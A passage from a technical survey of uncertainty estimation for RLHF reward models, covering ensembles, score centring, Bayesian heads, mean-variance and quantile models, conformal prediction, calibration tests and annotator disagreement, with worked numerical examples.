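Some methods give a response several scores and measure how much the scores differ, which mainly reveals epistemic uncertainty. Others train the reward model to output a range instead of a single number, which mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty from disagreement among the judges. A Bayesian head needs only one score because it measures how far a response lies from the training comparisons. Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by checking it against held-out judgements.

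### Why the gap between two scores is not enough

Some researchers treat a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty, but the gap alone doesn't show whether the judges disagreed or data was missing.

*RewardUQ* separates the two with a standard formula. Imagine many reward models that fit the training data about equally well, and let p be the probability that one of them gives to "judges prefer A". Then

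variance of the judges' choice = variance of p across models + average of p × (1 − p).

The variance of p across models is the epistemic part, and the average of p × (1 − p) is the aleatoric part. Suppose five models all give a gap of 0. Each predicts 50%, so the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If the five gaps are instead 3, 3, 0, −3 and −3, the average prediction is still 50%, but the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. More labels would help a great deal in the second case but not in the first.

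A single model gives only one gap for each pair of responses, so it can't separate these cases. A large gap is no more reliable than a small one. A model that has learned that longer answers are better may give a gap of 3, or a 95% probability that the longer response is preferred, even when both responses are unlike anything in its training data.

### Training several reward models

Where the comparisons settle how good a response is, separately trained reward models give it similar scores. Elsewhere, the scores depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. An ensemble of K models uses the mean of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty:

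r = (1/K) × Σ r_k

u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) ).

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty only if its members differ. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, gave each copy of a pretrained language model a new, random final layer and then fine-tuned all its weights. They also randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, separately for each member, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons and any two members shared only about a quarter.

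Those copies still share everything they learned in pretraining. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each one five times gave 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on familiar data hardly differed (the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points). Yet on two of the three tasks, reward models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

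Full ensembles need a lot of compute. Training five reward models of 8 billion parameters takes five times as much compute as training one, and all five have to score every response. If the models also use different pretraining seeds, each one needs its own pretraining run.

### A worked example

Five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Each response's interval is its mean score plus or minus β standard deviations, with β = 2.

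| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 1.35 to 2.45 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.05 to 1.15 |
| A minus B | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 2.27 |

The intervals for A and B do not overlap, so *RewardUQ* would count the preference for A as confident. The mean gap of 1.3 gives A a 79% chance of being preferred. To get bounds on this probability, *RewardUQ* takes the smallest and largest gaps that the two intervals allow:

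- lower bound: σ(1.35 − 1.15) = σ(0.20) = 55%
- upper bound: σ(2.45 − 0.05) = σ(2.40) = 92%.

Whether the intervals overlap depends on β. With β = 3, they would run from 1.08 to 2.72 and from −0.22 to 1.42, so they would overlap. *RewardUQ* uses β = 2 for ensembles of small heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. These values are design choices, so an interval with β = 2 is not guaranteed to contain the true reward 95% of the time.

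### Why rewards must be centred

Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one ensemble member may give two responses 2 and 1 while another gives them 7 and 6. If the two members' scores always differ by 5, they agree on every comparison. Yet the standard deviation of their scores is 3.5 for each response, which looks like serious disagreement.

The same thing can happen in the worked example. Add 3, −2, 0, 1 and −2 to the scores of models 1 to 5, for both responses:

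| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5.0 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 2.33 | −2.76 to 6.56 |
| Response B | 3.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 2.01 | −3.41 to 4.61 |
| A minus B | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 2.27 |

All five models still prefer A by the same margins, but the intervals now overlap almost completely. The bounds on the preference probability run from below 0.1% to above 99.9%. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the median and the minimum of the scores become meaningless too. The minimum mostly shows which member has the lowest constant.

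Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

η × ( r(chosen) + r(rejected) )².

The penalty is 9η for scores of 2 and 1, 169η for scores of 7 and 6, and zero for scores of 0.5 and −0.5. The gap is 1 in all three pairs, so the penalty removes the constant without changing the preference. *RewardUQ* uses the same term in its ensembles and describes it as crucial but often overlooked. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the constants may diverge again on unfamiliar ones. When two responses are available, the spread of the difference between their scores is a safer measure because any shared constant cancels.

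Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both spreads for ten reward models trained in the same way on the same data. They used RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs for testing reward models. The table gives average variances across the ten models:

| Part of RewardBench | Score of the preferred response | Difference between the two responses |
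|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat, hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If each model's errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference between the scores would be twice that of a single score. On reasoning it was about a hundredth of that, so almost all the apparent disagreement came from shifts that both responses shared. On chat it was more than a quarter, so a good deal of real disagreement remained. Similar texts also tend to get similar errors, which may explain some of the shared shift.

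Reward models trained on ratings don't have this problem. If annotators give a response 4 out of 5, every ensemble member is trained to predict 4.

### Small heads and adapters

An ensemble can share one language model and train only the heads, which each turn the model's final internal state, the embedding z, into a score. *RewardUQ* tests an ensemble of 20 heads, each a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the 20 heads have about 11 million weights, roughly 0.1% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model.

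Heads trained on the same embeddings and comparisons could easily become copies of each other, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty for moving a head's weights away from their random starting values. The heads still converge where the comparisons are informative enough to outweigh the penalty. Elsewhere, the penalty keeps the heads near their different starting points, so their scores continue to differ.

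The heads can be even smaller. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten linear heads on a language model with 2 billion parameters. Together they have 20,480 trainable weights and produce all ten scores in a single pass. But each head's only input is the embedding, so if the language model gives a strange response nearly the same embedding as a familiar one, all ten scores will be similar.

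Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets the members differ inside the language model as well. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction:

W + B × A,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side has length 16, the correction has 131,072 weights where W has 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trains eight such adapters, each with its own linear head. The adapters change the embedding itself, so two members can represent the same response differently. The price is that every response needs a separate pass for each adapter.

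*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) combines the two ideas by first fine-tuning a shared language model with several linear heads, then giving each ensemble member its own adapter.

### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, and the model scores the same response K times, each with a different random selection, called a mask. As in an ensemble, the mean of the scores is the reward estimate and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty, but Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model.

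*RewardUQ* tests a version of dropout that works on DPO's implied reward. It applies dropout just before the policy's output layer, which turns an embedding into probabilities for the next token. Each of its 20 masks changes the probability the policy assigns to a response, and so changes the implied reward. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so a mask can't make every response more probable by the same factor. Dropout on DPO therefore avoids the centring problem, although two masks may still produce different rewards for responses that nobody compared.

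The 20 masks share one pass through most of the policy, but the output layer runs once for each mask. With 150,000 possible tokens and embeddings of 2,560 numbers, that layer has 384 million weights, so running it 20 times takes about as much computation per token as one pass through a model with 7.7 billion parameters. The starting policy π₀ requires a separate pass.

Dropout is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but its scale depends on a setting. For a linear reward head with fixed weights, the standard deviation is proportional to

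√( q / (1 − q) ),

where q is the share of values set to zero. Raising q from 1% to 10% makes the same model look 3.3 times as unsure, without any change in the data. *RewardUQ* chose among rates of 1%, 5% and 10% by testing which worked best on validation data.

### A Bayesian linear head

The Bayesian method also starts from the embedding z and uses a single linear head, with reward r = θ · z. Instead of settling on one set of weights θ, it describes which weights are plausible given the comparisons. *RewardUQ* follows these steps:

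1. Before training, assume that the weights are normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ.
2. Find the most probable weights given the comparisons, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large weights.
3. Measure how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from that optimum.
4. Treat the plausible weights as normally distributed around the optimum, narrowly where the fit worsens fast and widely where it hardly changes. This is the Laplace approximation.

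The matrix H records how sharply the fit worsens in each direction:

H = Σ w × (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over all training comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight w is largest when the model finds a comparison hard to call. *RewardUQ* leaves it out, so that H can grow with each new comparison without a full recalculation. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then

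u = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z ).

In effect, u measures how much a response differs from the training comparisons. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for politeness and one for rigour. If λ = 1 and the responses in 99 comparisons differed by 1 in politeness and not at all in rigour, the diagonal entries of H are 100 for politeness and 1 for rigour. A response with embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. Adding three comparisons between responses that differ by 1 only in rigour raises the rigour entry to 4 and halves the second response's uncertainty to 0.5.

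Without w, H doesn't depend on the annotators' choices. Three verdicts on rigour therefore reduce the uncertainty by the same amount whether they agree or contradict each other, so u measures only epistemic uncertainty.

A form of the centring problem also affects uncertainty estimates. Suppose a third number in the embedding encodes the prompt's topic. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, and no comparison reduces the uncertainty about its weight. Responses with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) would each have an uncertainty of about 1, but the difference between them, (1, 0, 0), has an uncertainty of only 0.1. Putting the difference between the embeddings into the formula for u avoids the problem.

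The method takes little computation. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, H has 16.8 million entries, and once a developer has inverted it, each response needs one multiplication by its inverse. But the result depends on the embedding, because the method treats the language model's representation as correct and fixed.

A more elaborate Bayesian design, described by Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, covers both kinds of uncertainty. It represents each response as a set of random, non-negative factors and multiplies them by random global weights. The factors represent ambiguity in people's preferences, and the weights represent the model's lack of knowledge. The team trains simple approximate distributions for both, rewarding fit to the comparisons and penalizing distance from the prior assumptions. This division is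 an assumption of the model, and comparisons alone don't verify it.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

A reward model can also learn how widely judges' ratings of a response vary. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a model, URM, on ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For each attribute the head outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. Training minimises, up to a constant,

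(rating − μ)² / (2s²) + log s.

If a rating is 1 point away from μ, the loss is 1.31 with s = 0.5, 0.50 with s = 1 and 0.82 with s = 2, so the loss is higher when s is too small or too large. Over many similar responses, s approaches the typical distance between the ratings and the mean. URM combines the attribute scores into one reward by a weighted sum and adds up the variances.

The loss determines whether s describes the spread of people's ratings. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and training on its squared error. The expected squared error is (rating − μ)² + s², which is always lower for a smaller s, so training shrank s to around 0.01. This version ranked responses better on RewardBench, but its s no longer described the spread of ratings.

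The spread that URM learns measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the loss doesn't require it to be large on unfamiliar responses. Lou and colleagues therefore built URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different random seeds. They use the largest difference between any two members' scores as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

URM needs ratings, but most preference data consist of comparisons. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that it can learn a mean and a standard deviation from comparisons alone. In their model, PURM, each reward is normally distributed, and the chance that a judge prefers A is the average of σ(gap) over all the gaps that the two distributions allow. The gap is itself normally distributed, with

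mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation √( s_A² + s_B² ).

PURM estimates the average by drawing random reward gaps. More spread in the gap pulls the prediction towards 50%. With a mean gap of 2, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is 88% if the gap has no spread and about 78% if its standard deviation is 2. That spread raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.25 when the annotator preferred A, but lowers it from 2.13 to 1.49 when the annotator preferred B. Training therefore shrinks the spread for comparisons that the model predicts correctly and widens it for those it gets wrong.

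However, a single comparison can't show whether a doubtful prediction comes from a small gap or a wide spread. A gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 2 and a gap of 1.24 with no spread both give a predicted probability of 78%. *RewardUQ* makes the related point that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model already treats the judge's choice as random and the reward as fixed. Making the rewards random too only flattens the sigmoid curve. PURM must therefore infer the spread from patterns across many comparisons.

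Sun and colleagues don't use s itself as the final uncertainty, because a spread of 1 matters more when scores are close together than when they are far apart. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with that of another response, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√( 2 s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) × exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / ( 4 (s₁² + s₂²) ) ).

The overlap between two reward distributions is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they separate. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 0.88 when their means are 1 apart and 0.14 when their means are 4 apart. PURM averages the overlap between a response's distribution and those of many other responses, up to a million recent ones during reinforcement learning.

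This average has two weaknesses. First, it compares scores across prompts, but PURM learns from comparisons, so those scores contain the arbitrary constants that centring is supposed to remove. Second, a response that scores far above all the others overlaps with hardly any of them, so it counts as certain even if the reward model has overrated it.

### Quantile regression

A mean and a variance describe ratings that cluster around one value, but annotators can split into groups. If half of them rate a joke 1 and the other half rate it 5, the mean is 3, which nobody gave. Quantile regression can describe such a split because it predicts several quantiles of the distribution, such as the 90% quantile, the value that 90% of ratings fall below.

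To learn the quantile at level τ, a model minimises the pinball loss:

- τ × (rating − prediction) if the rating is above the prediction
- (1 − τ) × (prediction − rating) if it is below.

At τ = 0.9, the quantile loss is 0.9 for a rating one point above the prediction and 0.1 for a rating one point below it. Raising the prediction slightly reduces the loss by 0.9 per unit for each rating above the prediction and increases it by 0.1 per unit for each rating below. These changes balance when nine ratings lie below the prediction for each one above, so the prediction is then the 90% quantile.

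Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, applies quantile regression to a fixed language model with 8 billion parameters. For each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, a set of linear layers predicts evenly spaced quantiles. A second small network weights the attributes based on the prompt. This network is trained on comparisons, but the quantile layers need ratings.

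Dorka combines attributes by averaging their quantiles at each level. This implicitly assumes that a judge who is harsh about helpfulness is equally harsh about harmlessness. If the two ratings are unrelated, high ratings on one attribute partly cancel low ratings on the other, and the true distribution of the combined score is narrower than the method's estimate. The method targets aleatoric uncertainty. As with URM's variance, nothing in its design makes the quantiles spread out where training data are scarce.

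### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees that an interval contains the true value as often as it should. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by testing the intervals on held-out cases. It works with any model that predicts a number and doesn't require retraining it. In the simplest version:

1. Set aside n responses with known ratings that the model has not trained on.
2. Record how far the model's prediction is from each rating.
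3. To cover a share 1 − α of new cases, sort these errors and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Use that error as the half-width of the interval around every new prediction.

With 99 held-out ratings and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.8, every interval is the prediction plus or minus 0.8. If a new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the new rating.

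In this version every interval has the same width, so it can't show which responses have more uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from quantile regression, which gives some responses wider ranges than others. Suppose the quantiles divide the range of possible rewards into 20 bins, each meant to contain 5% of ratings. Eighteen neighbouring bins should then cover 90%. If it takes 19 bins to cover 90% of the held-out ratings, the method uses the narrowest run of 19 neighbouring bins for each new response. Pan and colleagues hold out 20% of their training data for this step.

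The basic guarantee holds only on average across responses. If one response in ten is unusual, intervals that cover 94% of ordinary responses but only 50% of unusual ones still cover about 90% overall. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage also approaches the target for nearly every individual response as the data grow without limit, provided the learned quantiles approach the true ones. Their proof also assumes that the distribution of ratings for each response has a single peak, which excludes the split opinions that quantile regression can otherwise represent.

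The guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's responses, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable.

Since conformal prediction only needs predictions and known ratings, it also works for language models acting as judges. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it to put intervals with 90% target coverage around a judge's ratings from a single run, and adjusts the endpoints to fit a whole-number scale. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies the same approach to several judges. An interval's width reflects all sources of error combined, so a wide interval doesn't show whether people disagree or the model lacks data. The intervals are also built to contain annotators' ratings, including any bias the annotators share.

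### The methods compared

K is the number of ensemble members or dropout masks, and a pass is one run of a response through the language model.

| Method | Uncertainty captured | Training cost | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Epistemic | K full models | K passes |
| Small heads | Epistemic, within a shared embedding | Slightly more than one model | One pass |
| LoRA adapters | Epistemic | K light fine-tuning runs | K passes |
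| Dropout on DPO | Epistemic, scaled by the dropout rate | One policy | Two passes, plus K runs of the output layer |
| Bayesian linear head | Epistemic, within a fixed embedding | One linear head and one matrix | One pass and a matrix product |
| URM | Aleatoric | One model, with ratings | One pass |
| URME | Both | Three models, with ratings | Three passes |
| PURM | Aleatoric by design | One model, with comparisons | One pass, plus overlaps with stored responses |
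| Quantile regression | Aleatoric | Small layers on a fixed model, with ratings | One pass |
| Conformal prediction | Total error, not separated | Held-out ratings only | Same as the underlying model |

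## How far can these uncertainty estimates be trusted, and why are they hard to calibrate?

Reward models often predict fairly accurately how likely a judge is to prefer one response to another, but estimates of the error in those predictions have proved much less reliable. In the most direct test, disagreement within an ensemble explained at most 13% of the variation in actual error. Calibration is hard partly because votes between two responses contain little information about why a choice was close. Optimisation makes it harder by selecting overrated responses and moving the policy away from the calibration data.

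### Does disagreement predict error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters and agreed with the human choice only 61% to 65% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Their predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models.

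They then used the ensemble to choose which comparisons to label. At each step the program drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and requested a label for the most promising one, up to a total of 4,096. They tried three ways of choosing:

- the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly picked member.

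None of the methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than labelling randomly chosen comparisons. The first method failed because one more label adds little information where people choose almost at random. Selecting comparisons by variance across ensemble members was meant to avoid such cases.

To find out why it didn't, Gleave and Irving needed the true preference probability for every comparison, which human labels don't reveal. They replaced the humans with an "oracle" labeller:

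1. Train one reward model on all the human comparisons and treat its probabilities as the truth.
2. Draw artificial labels from them, so that a summary with a 70% probability wins with a 70% chance.
3. Train an ensemble on part of the data with these labels.
4. Measure the ensemble's error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between this error and the variance across members.

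A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more disagreement always goes with a larger error, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. If the relationship has the usual bell-shaped form, a correlation of 0.36 means that, of two comparisons picked at random, the one with more disagreement also has the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

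Small ensembles also measure their own disagreement poorly. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K normally distributed scores as

√( 2 / (K − 1) ),

which is 71% for five members. For 42 members it is 22%, so this kind of noise can't be the main reason why even the largest ensemble did so badly. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but staying close also leaves the members little room to differ. Training members on different random halves of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models separately, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did.

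The experiment covered a single task, and its models are very small by current standards. ActPRM, which Duan and colleagues used to select solutions for step labelling, did halve the number of labels needed, using an ensemble of small heads. Its labels record whether a step in a mathematical solution is correct, which people dispute less than the quality of a summary. That may be why uncertainty was a better guide there.

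### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compared small heads, LoRA adapters, dropout on DPO and a Bayesian linear head on RewardBench. It counts a prediction as true if the preferred response gets the higher reward, and as confident if the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that the reward model gets right with confidence, and the confident-false rate is the share that it gets wrong with confidence. With CT and CF for these two rates and W for the share of correct predictions, the ranking score is

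CT / (W + 0.2 × (1 − W)) − CF / ((1 − W) + 0.2 × W).

Three invented reward models, each right on 80 of 100 comparisons, show what this score favours:

| Reward model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide intervals | 40 | 2 | 95% | 0.42 |
| Narrower intervals | 60 | 10 | 86% | 0.44 |
| No intervals, always confident | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.40 |

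A developer who wants to act only on safe predictions would choose the first model, but the second has the highest score. The third scores nearly as high without estimating any uncertainty. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score's trade-offs may not suit every use.

The comparison used three training sets of 62,000 to 273,000 preference pairs and language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The adapters and dropout were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings but fell behind the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest dataset.

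The choice of starting model had a large effect. Some runs began from general Qwen3 models and others from versions already trained on about 26 million preference comparisons. Small heads and the Bayesian head, which rely on fixed embeddings, did much better with the preference-trained versions. With the general models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also train the language model itself. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which started from general models, could have got better results from a different starting model.

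For the two model sizes examined most closely, the expected calibration error of the predicted probabilities stayed below 0.1. A separate measure of error in the bounds, which counts only how far the actual win rate falls outside them, stayed below 0.01. If the lower bound on a preference is 60% and the response wins 55% of the time, the error is 0.05, whereas a lower bound of 10% would give no error. Intervals from 0% to 100% would therefore have zero error, so a low value means little without a high confident-true rate.

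Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger models. Its supplementary results offer some support, since confident errors declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased. But its calibration plots show slight overconfidence in the smaller model instead, among its few confident predictions. Overconfidence in larger models is therefore a plausible explanation, but these results don't establish it.

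*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates separately from the complications of training a policy. All its test responses come from a fixed benchmark, so its calibration figures don't apply to the responses a policy learns to write when trained against the reward model.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so they can't show whether a prediction of 50% reflects a close choice or a lack of training data. Collecting several votes on the same pair helps distinguish the two. If ten people split five to five, the prediction was right, but if all ten choose the same response, more training data could improve it.

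Ten votes on one pair cost as much as one vote on each of ten pairs, so the number needed per pair matters. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that text classifiers need only a few annotators per item to match the spread of human labels, but many to rank items by how uncertain people are about them. Softening every label by the same amount can replace the extra annotators for matching the spread, but not for ranking. A developer needs such a ranking to lower only the doubtful rewards or to request labels where they help most.

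Some uncertainty remains undetermined even with unlimited votes. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that predict a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is then

Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √( s_A² + s_B² ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all means and all standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every one of these probabilities unchanged.

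This matters as soon as a developer uses the variance. Suppose response A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and response B has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 81%. It is still 81% if all four numbers are ten times as large, so no comparison could reveal which set of numbers is right. But if the developer subtracts each response's variance from its mean, to be cautious, A wins with the original numbers (0 against −0.25) and B wins with the larger ones (−25 against −90).

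Fang and colleagues solve this with two absolute labels per response, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two thresholds on the reward scale, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judges who place the response above each. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judges find a response acceptable and 50% find it good. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

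In experiments on four datasets where annotators disagreed, the method improved reward modelling, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning. But preference datasets rarely include absolute labels, so the team derived them from the scores of another reward model or a language-model judge. The estimated spread therefore depends on what that scorer rates as acceptable or good. It also measures only how much people's opinions vary, not uncertainty due to missing training data.

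### Annotators who want different things

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise around one true reward. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most come from causes such as vague tasks and differing tastes in style. If so, averaging more votes won't produce an answer everybody accepts.

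Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 10, mentioning it adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons with answers that don't.

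Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here equals the average probability that a response wins against the others. This ranking generally matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context affects the value of all responses in the same random way. Otherwise the two can differ, and no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons, however many there are. Disagreement within an ensemble can therefore vanish as the data grow, because all members converge on the same Borda ranking, even where that ranking favors responses that don't mention the grant to the students who need it.

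To address this, they predict a distribution of values for each response. They tested the method on a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without labeling which criterion applied to each. From the predicted distributions, they calculated the share of the variation in value that the response explains. With a mean-and-variance model, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. The drop shows that the method can detect a conflict between criteria even when the data doesn't record which one was used.

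Another test used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of pairs. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of their predicted distributions reduced this to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for one that predicts probabilities for a set of fixed values. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. Without this ranking method, both models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard one did, in over 30% of pairs.

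Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep a single true reward and let annotators differ in reliability. The chance that a person prefers A is

σ( reliability × (r_A − r_B) ).

When two responses differ in reward by 1, a person with a reliability of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a person with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A person with a negative reliability tends to pick the worse one. Liu and colleagues estimated rewards and reliability together from 42,306 comparisons by 1,500 people in 75 countries, using background details such as age, education and experience with language models. They estimated that people somewhat familiar with language models were more reliable than the baseline group, and that people unsure whether they had used one were less reliable.

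The method also gives confidence intervals for the rewards. In simulations designed to satisfy its assumptions, the 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time. In a comparison of real answers, two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so Liu and colleagues count the comparison as a tie. Over 805 prompts, one language model had only six more wins than the other.

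However, the intervals for reward differences are probably too wide. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards, which would be right if the errors were independent. But both rewards come from the same fitted weights, so much of the error is shared and should cancel, as with centring in ensembles. For example, two answers with identical embeddings would have a reward difference of exactly zero, but this calculation would still put a wide interval around it.

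The larger objection is that this model assumes a single true reward. A low-income student who prefers answers about grants looks unreliable because the student's choices go against the majority's. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drops this assumption and trains a set of reward functions to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each response. Disagreement within such a set represents differences between people rather than a lack of data.

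### Labels that lose the strength of a preference

Developers who do collect several votes often keep only the majority's choice. Hahami and colleagues point out that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 then become the same label. The Bradley–Terry loss for a majority label keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, so training pushes both predictions towards certainty. If the label is instead the share of votes, called a soft label, the loss is smallest at a gap of

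log( share / (1 − share) ),

which is 0.04 for a share of 0.51 and 4.6 for a share of 0.99.

Hahami and colleagues blame the Bradley–Terry loss for the problem and recommend training with the Brier score instead, but they report no experiment on this. Since the Bradley–Terry loss already has the right minimum when the labels are vote shares, changing the labels should matter more than changing the loss.

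The best measurements come from ordinary classifiers. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), a smoothed version of the ECE was 0.019 after training on the full distribution of annotators' labels and 0.082 after training on majority labels. Training on individual votes did as well as training on vote shares, and it predicted the distribution of votes better when there were only a few annotators per item. Developers can therefore use the usual kind of training data instead of soft labels, as long as they keep the minority's votes. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) similarly found that, in image classification, soft labels from people brought predictions closer to the human votes on disputed images.

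Soft labels calibrate the preference probability but do not identify its causes. As Fang and colleagues note, a Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only as a small gap in reward. Two jokes that each delight half the audience and annoy the other half will therefore look the same to the model as two jokes that everyone finds mildly funny.

### What a low calibration error can hide

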